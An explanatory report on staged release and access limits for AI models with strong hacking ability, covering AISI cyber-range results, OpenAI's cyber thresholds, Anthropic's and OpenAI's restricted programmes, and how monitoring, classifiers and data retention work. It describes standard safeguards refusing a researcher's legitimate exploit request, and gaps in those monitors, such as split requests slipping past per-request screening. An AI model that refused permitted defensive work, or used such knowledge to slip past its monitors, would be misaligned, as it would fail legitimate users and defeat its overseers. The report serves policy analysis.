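# Access Restrictions and Staged Release for AI Models with Offensive Cyber Capability

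## What these models can do and how they reach users

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find software flaws, build attacks from them or break into computer networks. Some models can find flaws that nobody had noticed and write working attacks that use them, with little or no human help. Programmers who repair software want the same ability, so developers have reason to release such models despite the risk of attacks. During 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly settled on staged release, which means making a model available to larger groups, or with fewer limits, over time.

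People who study the problem disagree about what the limits should be. Some would give the strongest models first to a few selected companies, while others would give them to anyone who can prove who they are and what they work on. Others would stop the model from carrying out attacks by itself, whoever asks. Some people defend wide release, and some think governments should decide. All of these positions rely on claims about what the models can already do.

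### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Suppose a few hundred clinics use the same program to send patients their test results. After a patient logs in, the patient's browser requests a document by number, and the program displays it. The programmer forgot to make the program check that the document belongs to that patient, so anyone with an account can read a stranger's results by requesting a different number.

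For three years nobody notices the flaw. It is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so have had zero days to fix. Then a security researcher comes across the missing check. To find out whether it matters, she writes a few lines of code that request one document after another and save whatever comes back. Those lines are an exploit, meaning code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. She runs them on a test copy filled with invented patients, and the result convinces a sceptical maintainer that the problem is real. If she had run them against a real clinic, she would have stolen medical records.

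Security professionals call such work dual use because it serves both defence and attack. The two uses differ only at the end, in whose computer the code runs on and what happens to the results. Until then, requests for help from defenders and attackers look the same, which makes it hard to restrict an AI model.

The maintainers write a patch, a small change that adds the missing check, and publish it on 1 May. A clinic with automatic updates installs it that night. Another, whose only technician comes on Thursdays, takes three weeks, and a few never install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix being published and users installing it. This gap is dangerous because the patch reveals where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out an exploit, and use it on clinics that have not updated. A model that reads code quickly speeds up both the maintainers' work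 and the attacker's.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute has measured

The most complete public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on them for Anthropic's newest model.

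Exercises like these test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to break into one machine, collect anything useful, move to the next and recover when something fails. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through alone. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Going from initial reconnaissance to full control takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model can read and write up to 100 million tokens, which are fragments of words.

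Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested soon afterward, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system that the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards these skills as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If that is right, training a model to program better also makes it better at hacking, so a developer cannot avoid the question of access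 by declining to train for hacking.

Performance also rises log-linearly with computing effort, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind AISI's first two ranges. Multiplying the computing budget by a given factor adds roughly the same amount of progress each time, and the paper found no plateau. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calculated that a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so money is not much of an obstacle at this scale.

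AISI uses time horizons to track the trend over years. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it can complete with a given reliability, which AISI sets at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

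Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then ran ahead of both trends. A rough calculation gives an idea of how far. To grow from 16 minutes to eight hours, a horizon must double almost five times, which at 4.7 months each takes about 23 months. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. (Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best of its day, so the comparison flatters the newer model a little.)

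AISI does not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and its test can no longer provide much evidence either way. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. It also caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The older part of the curve is more robust, since leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

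### A harder network, and what it still leaves out

AISI planted a weak route in both early ranges for models to find, and neither range had the defensive tools of a well-run company. So AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted way in.

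AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the single fastest run. AISI seems to have found the models' methods as striking as their speed. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

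Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The earlier ranges also did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. These results therefore show that a model can find a way through a network, but not whether it could do so unnoticed. One outside measurement suggests that the ability to go unnoticed has grown more slowly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reported a sharp rise in cyber capability overall, but scored the model at 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

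Zero Energy was easier than a real target in other ways. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the security updates of recent months. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But a small network without cloud services or real users offers fewer ways in, and the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a person steering them. AISI calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

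The most important test condition for questions of access is that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. These are the trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen for signs of misuse) and monitoring that block or detect harmful use. The Zero Energy result therefore shows what the models can do without safeguards, while a member of the public who asks the released version for the same help would face them.

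### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, which ties capability levels to the protections the company must have in place. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale. It may do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems whose owners have closed the usual ways in) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities of practical use to an attacker.

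A model reaches Critical, the top level, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A High model mostly makes attacks cheaper and more numerous, while a Critical one could do work that has until now needed the best human specialists.

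OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it still placed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level in July. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

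Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because its training data might have included those vulnerabilities, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 from the summer of 2026. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the exercise. Experts also directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working exploit chains for both.

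Irregular's outside tests only partly fit this. The firm concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems because the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The significance of that finding depends heavily on what counts as hardened, which has no agreed threshold. AISI says that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating. That result is relevant to the second condition, a new attack developed from a broad goal, but the missing security team and the setup error limit what it shows.

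### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

Staged release is older than any of these models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only its smallest version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases, since anyone could keep a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative he called structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a controlled interface. The developer can then set limits, watch for misuse and later withdraw permission.

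The main releases of 2026 combine the two ideas. Anthropic at first let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, through a partner programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. In June Anthropic launched a public model, Claude Fable 5, alongside a restricted one, Mythos 5, as Torres (2026) reported in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI*. The current pair are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards that Mythos lacks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that government directives had forced Anthropic to pull earlier models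 in the series.

OpenAI offers its general models with cyber safeguards switched on, and less restricted versions through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) dates both tiers to 10 August. OpenAI initially released the first Astra model only to some organisations, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reports that the model's successor went straight to paying users in November.

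| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Paying ChatGPT users, with cyber safeguards |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected organisations, through Project Glasswing |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI | Security specialists whom OpenAI had vetted |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | All users, with strong cyber safeguards |
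| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Authorised organisations |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Anyone, as downloadable weights |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | General users, with cyber safeguards; from August, Daybreak Blue members with fewer |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | Daybreak Red members |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Some organisations at first; advanced cyber functions in stages, through Daybreak |
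| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Security teams that OpenAI admits to Daybreak |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | All users, with strong cyber safeguards |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Organisations that pass Anthropic's verification |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Paying ChatGPT users and developers; a more permissive version for approved Daybreak users |

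Unlike the other models in this list, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is open-weight. Anyone can download, run and modify it outside the developer's control, so neither staging nor structured access applies once it is released. When AISI tested it, it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model and performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

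## What each distribution channel lets users do and lets the provider stop

Whether a provider can withdraw a model depends on the distribution channel, the route by which the model reaches users, and not on how well the model breaks into networks. OpenAI could switch off GPT-6.2 Astra, but Z.ai cannot take back GLM-5.2. Users can talk to a model in a public chat or use a coding agent, in which the model edits files and runs commands on a computer. Their own programs can call the model through an API (application programming interface), which the developer provides directly or through a cloud company that resells it. Users can also buy a finished product that runs the model in the background and returns only a result, apply for a restricted tier or programme where the model refuses less, or download the weights and run the model themselves.

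The security researcher who found the missing check in the clinics' software can serve as an example for all six. Suppose she now asks a model to examine the network service that sends out test results and to prove that a flaw in it is real. She still has her test copy, but a thief who wants medical records could type the same request and give a real clinic's address.

| Channel | Who can reach the model | How far the model can automate an attack | What the provider sees | Can the provider cut off an account? | Can the provider undo the release? |
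|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Anyone with an account | Little; it gives advice and code, and the user does the rest | Whole conversations | Yes, though the user may open another | Yes, for future use |
| Coding agent | Anyone with a suitable account | Many steps in a row, within the safeguards | Requests and the output of the model's commands | Yes | Yes, for future use |
| API, direct or resold | Developers and companies, and through them their customers | Whole operations in many copies at once, within the safeguards | Requests and answers, but little about who is behind them; no lasting record under zero data retention | Yes, but this also cuts off the account holder's own customers | Yes, for future use |
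| Result-only product | Customers of the product | Finding flaws in volume; the customer cannot direct an attack | The code and the findings, or a partner's requests | Yes, directly or through the partner | Yes, for future use |
| Restricted tier or programme | People and organisations that the developer has approved | Whole operations, with fewer refusals | The same as for the chat, agent or API in use, plus a verified identity | Yes | Yes, for future use |
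| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware, or the money to rent it | Whole operations, with safeguards the user can remove | Nothing | No | No |

The developer can prevent only future use by withdrawing the model. An exploit the thief has already saved keeps working until the maintainers fix the flaw and the clinics install the fix.

### Chat and coding agents

In a chat, the model supplies text and a person does everything else. The researcher pastes in code, reads the reply and runs any test herself. How much the reply helps depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example close to hers, in which a user asked for a working exploit for a published vulnerability in order to check a fix. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered to write a tool that looks for vulnerable versions of the software, or rules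 for spotting attacks in logs. Those would help with a published vulnerability, but the researcher's flaw is a zero-day, so nobody has a list of affected versions, and she would leave the chat without her proof. The same refusal would deny the thief his exploit. Even if the model had helped him, he would have had to carry out every step by hand at each clinic.

A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code removes most of that manual work. It comes with a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model reads the code, writes a test, runs it, looks at the error and tries again, so the researcher can leave it working on her test copy for the afternoon. The provider sees more than it would in a chat because the output of each command goes back to the model, but that output may not show whose computer the commands ran on.

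OpenAI has added a monitor to its Astra models that checks their reasoning and actions for anything the user did not authorise. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. A task run through the API stops, presumably because there may be nobody to ask. The review protects a researcher whose model strays from her test copy into a real clinic's systems, but it does not stop a thief, who would approve the action. To stop thieves, OpenAI relies on refusals and misuse classifiers, and it makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

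Coding agents can also run unattended. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends the command-line version of Codex for automation at scale, provided that the customer already has a trusted pipeline to run it in. Using a script to start a coding agent a thousand times is more like using the API than using a chat.

### The API and its resellers

An API lets users send requests from programs and attach their own harness. OpenAI noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that sophisticated harnesses were already getting stronger capabilities out of existing models.

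Users can also run many copies at once. If the safeguards allowed it, the thief could assign one copy to each of 300 clinics and have the results by morning. A GPT-6.2 Astra run that got through Zero Energy typically cost $168, so 300 such runs would cost about $50,000. The clinics would probably cost less, because a missing check is far easier to exploit than Zero Energy.

Classifiers screen API traffic too, but the provider knows less about what it is screening. OpenAI warned that it may have little direct view of the user, the environment or the purpose of a request when customers come through another company's platform. It said it might therefore limit its more permissive cyber models there.

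Anthropic addresses the same problem by attaching its rules to the model. Customers can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, versions 5 to 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, whose rules on data retention, safety review and access apply on every platform. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told its customers the same when it launched Fable 5.1. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Bedrock, but customers there still need OpenAI's approval. A developer can therefore keep control of its model when other companies resell it, provided it insists on doing so.

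A provider has a harder time keeping control when its API customers build products for customers of their own. The provider may see only one account for a product with thousands of users, and closing that account cuts off all of them for what one user did.

### What the provider can remember

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider deletes an API customer's requests and the model's answers once it has processed them, which suits banks, hospitals and law firms. The provider's safeguards still screen each request on arrival, but they screen each one separately, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and cannot connect it with earlier requests. If the thief sent three hundred requests in an evening, each naming a different clinic, any one of them might pass for ordinary web programming, though the full set would not.

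OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default. It grants zero data retention only to customers it has approved, and holds them responsible for how their own users behave. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for all Mythos-class traffic, which includes the public Fable models. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026).

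Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as state espionage, extortion campaigns and persistent attempts at a jailbreak, which means getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Automated systems do the routine checking. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for instance, those systems have flagged it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

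*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the requirement prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models and led Microsoft to restrict their use internally. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, announced an alternative that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse and send alerts to the customer's staff.

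The 30-day rule remains the default, but during the transition Anthropic lets eligible companies use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for internal work. On Amazon's cloud, this exception runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Real-time classifiers still screen these companies' traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception if it finds misuse.

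OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. The customer also controls the stored content or the keys to it in that system, but OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act.

That difference matters most when the attacker is the customer. If a thief has stolen a bank's login, the bank is a victim and will want to know. Anthropic says it has seen such thefts and that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. But if the attacker works on the bank's security team, an alert that goes only to the bank may reach the attacker. Under OpenAI's design, somebody outside the bank would at least learn that there had been an alert. OpenAI has also reserved the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer, after written notice.

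### Products that return only a result

Most users of Anthropic's strongest models have no direct access to them. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harm. It says the risk is much lower if the user can receive only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. It therefore built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and is available to any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic states in *Claude Security* that these customers do not need to join its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted defenders reduced safeguards on other models.

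A customer connects up to eight code repositories to a project. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes how the system runs, who can reach it and which risks the customer accepts. It then scans the code, reviews its findings and reports those that pass. It scans again when programmers change the code. The customer can open a finding in Claude Code and have a model write the fix, but only a model the customer already has access to, and a person must approve the patch.

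The researcher would therefore not ask for anything. If she works for the company that makes the clinics' software, she would just connect the code and wait, perhaps for hours. The scan would probably rate the missing check "High", the level Anthropic uses for serious flaws that require a login or do only partial damage. She would also get the lines of code at fault and a suggested patch, but not an exploit to run. The explanation would be enough for many maintainers, though the sceptical maintainer might still want to see a stranger's test results appear on the screen.

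Anthropic's argument is weaker in the thief's case. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* says each finding includes an explanation of how an attacker would reach the flaw and exploit it. For the clinics' software, that explanation is practically the whole attack, since anyone who learns that the service never checks whose document it is sending can work out the rest. For a flaw in how a browser handles memory, turning the description into a working exploit can take an expert weeks or require a strong model with few safeguards. So the product withholds a great deal when the hard part is exploiting the flaw, but very little when the hard part was finding it. A thief with a good finding can also take it to another model, including one he has downloaded.

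Anthropic's terms allow customers to scan only code that they own and have the rights to scan, and they exclude outside open-source projects. To connect code, an administrator installs an Anthropic app on the company's GitHub account, or enters an address and an access token for code stored elsewhere. Either step shows that the customer can read the code, but not that the customer owns it, since anyone can read open-source code and a thief can read stolen private code. Anthropic's setup instructions require no further proof of ownership, so the restriction depends largely on the contract and on Anthropic noticing when a customer breaks it.

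The product also limits the kind of output more than the amount. An older Anthropic guide, *Getting started with Claude Security*, advises customers to run several scans at once, and current customers can send findings straight to their own systems through an API. Users cannot put questions to Mythos, because the chat attached to each project runs on a different model, but they can influence what Claude reports by editing the threat model and adding documents.

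Even so, Anthropic's claim is fairly sound for break-ins. The thief cannot use Claude Security to scan a clinic's live systems, ask Mythos for an exploit or tell it to try again when something fails. He also needs an Enterprise account, and the product does not support zero data retention. The risk that he will find flaws in code he should not have is reduced less, and the reduction depends on how well Anthropic detects misuse.

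Anthropic limits its best model, Mythos, quite strictly to this channel, the Enterprise product. Its Claude Security plugin runs similar scans inside Claude Code, in a command-line shell or in GitHub's automation service, but uses whatever models the customer's account already includes. Anthropic directs customers who want Mythos to the Enterprise product.

Security companies are building models into their own tools on the same principle. CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz were among the first to integrate Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. In August Anthropic said it was working with partners to add Mythos 5. A tool that repairs vulnerabilities might run Mythos on a set task and show the customer a list of patches, without letting the customer type requests to the model.

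OpenAI lets its partners embed a model in a product that performs limited tasks and returns selected outputs, or sell a service in which their own trained staff operate the model. Check Point, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to investigate possible attack paths and test whether a risk is exploitable, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access to the model stays with the partner, not the customer.

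A managed service would give the researcher everything she asked for. Her company would hire a consultancy, agree on which systems it may test, and receive a report that includes a demonstration on the test copy. The thief would have to persuade professional testers that he may authorise an attack on somebody else's clinic. This checks ownership much better than an access token does. However, the consultancy's staff would have direct access to the model, so the risk that Anthropic describes would shift to them and their passwords.

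### Restricted tiers and programmes

A restricted tier gives users direct access with fewer safeguards, based on who they are. In an example OpenAI published, a user with verified access, which depends on identity and security checks, asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit that the standard version had refused to provide. The model built a small vulnerable server, wrote an exploit for it and documented both. When the user then asked it to run the exploit against a live address, it declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive, accepted that request. It prepared the attack on the live address and tried it on a local test server, which it compromised.

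OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the three responses differ mainly in what the model refused to do. The middle access level is enough for the researcher because she has a test copy, while the thief needs the top one.

The current Daybreak tiers are less evenly spaced than that example suggests. According to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced cyber requests in a test with its standard safeguards and about 2% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. Blue evidently makes little difference for advanced security work. It doesn't change refusals at all for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on for Blue members and relaxes them only for Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply to join.

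OpenAI also controls where members use these models. Reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or a particular API project. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so someone who stole a member's key would usually have to get inside the member's network to use it. Projects with zero data retention generally have to adopt Private Safety Processing. Ordinary members may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. Doing either would again let one account hide thousands of people.

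OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told members to move to a newer model. This is a routine retirement, but the company could also remove a model from the API in an emergency.

### Open weights

Researchers and criminals alike can run an open-weight model themselves, without anyone else seeing their requests. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, so AISI concludes that a developer permanently loses the ability to enforce them when it publishes the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, but they can use the same model elsewhere. Refusals trained into the model remain when the weights are published, but people who have the weights can often remove them easily. Even intact refusals made little difference in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally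 refused a task, and AISI got past those refusals with little effort.

Running such a model is also cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on one of its simulated networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro is weaker, however, and did not get as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

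The developer's loss of control over open-weight models benefits honest users. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, which is more private than any zero-retention agreement. The developer cannot change or retire the hospital's copy. Researchers can study the weights directly, and some of AISI's safety work depends on this.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can loosen or tighten the safeguards after release. OpenAI launched Astra with safeguards that it expected to hinder users more than it ultimately wanted, and planned to widen access later. It could also have tightened them if they had proved too weak. Z.ai can't change the safeguards on copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. It can publish a version with better safeguards, but a thief who has the old version has no reason to switch.

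## The case for giving a few partners access first

Supporters of partner programmes expect a developer to eventually publish an open-weight model that matches Claude Mythos at hacking, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do. Attackers would then have that capability permanently. A rival could reach that level unintentionally, since Mythos Preview's own hacking skills did not come from special cyber training, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On this view, developers can still decide who gets the capability first, even if they cannot keep it from attackers forever.

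The order matters because a flaw stays fixed once it has been repaired. Suppose the maintainers of the clinics' software get a strong model in April and the thief gets an equally good one in October. The maintainers find the missing check in April and publish a patch, and most clinics have installed it by summer. In October the thief can use the flaw only against clinics that never updated. If both sides had got the model in April, they would have raced to find flaws, and the thief would have needed only one that the maintainers had missed. The months between April and October are the head start, when defenders have a capability that attackers cannot yet freely obtain.

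This also explains why a developer might begin with very few organisations. One patch from the maintainers protects several hundred clinics. If each clinic had the model instead, they might all find the same flaw but be unable to change the code. Every organisation with access is also another place where someone could steal a password or misuse an account. The first few dozen members can protect billions of people if they make operating systems and browsers, while later members each add less protection for roughly the same risk.

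The argument assumes that partners can repair software faster than the capability spreads. A successful programme also produces many patches, and each one opens a patch gap that attackers can use.

### The theory of differential access

Policy researchers worked out a theory of this approach in 2025, a year before Anthropic tried it on a large scale. They called it differential access, meaning that a developer shapes access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage. They complained that developers usually asked what harm a model could do and seldom asked which defenders could use it safely. If a developer refuses everyone, an attacker might still steal the model or build a similar one, and would then face defenders who had never worked with anything like it. Because of this danger, which the researchers called an "offensive overhang", even their most restrictive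 approach normally gives some defenders access.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open models already match | As many defenders as possible, often along with everyone else | The developer has little oversight, and attackers benefit too |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Defenders whom the developer has checked, often in tiers | Checks take time, and large organisations may pass them more easily |
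| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give a poorly funded gang the powers of a state | A select few, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without |

To choose between them, a developer first scores the model in each area of cyber skill. The researchers suggest AISI's scale, which runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's highest score sets its overall level, so the developer would treat a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level.

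The developer then assesses the defenders' maturity and criticality. Maturity covers how well an organisation protects its own systems and whether it has the staff to use the model. Criticality is how much other people depend on the organisation. As a rule, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to get access.

Organisations that rank high on both measures, such as the makers of major operating systems, come first. The researchers call them keystone defenders. A power company may be just as critical but have decades-old control equipment and nobody who understands AI. Under the theory, such companies also get priority, though often the practical way to help them is to equip the firms that supply and guard their networks. Independent security researchers, like the woman who found the missing check, are mature but less critical. They get access later and would be among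 the first to lose it if a model's capability jumped.

However, repairing widely used software does not stop every kind of attack. The researchers listed five sets of attacks on critical infrastructure, and in three of them the attackers exploited no major software vulnerability. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the weakness was a remote login that did not require a second proof of identity, which no software maker could have fixed with a patch. Five hand-picked cases are weak evidence about attacks in general.

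### The launch of Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven launch partners besides itself (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were the software and cloud companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, which many partners had already been using for several weeks. The partners were to search their own systems for flaws, and the additional organisations could also scan open-source software.

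The launch closely matched the theory, whether or not Anthropic had it in mind. The researchers had given Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco as examples of keystone defenders, and all six were represented. The programme had about 50 members and no public release, which made it close to Deny by Default.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if split evenly among the first 50. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were worth 25 times as much as the donations, but they could only pay for running the model,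 not for the time volunteer maintainers need to work through bug reports.

Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs and try them on a less capable model. It promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

### Who got in, and on what terms

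Anthropic has published its general criteria but no full list of members or rejected applicants. At the launch it described the members as organisations that build or maintain critical software. When it enlarged the programme in June, it gave a more exact test in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on the company behind the clinics' software would affect far fewer.

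Partners are chosen by criticality. To address maturity, Anthropic also required each new organisation to meet security requirements before getting access, but it did not specify them in the June announcement. Partners agreed to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's technical documentation in *Project Glasswing*, they may use the model only for cybersecurity.

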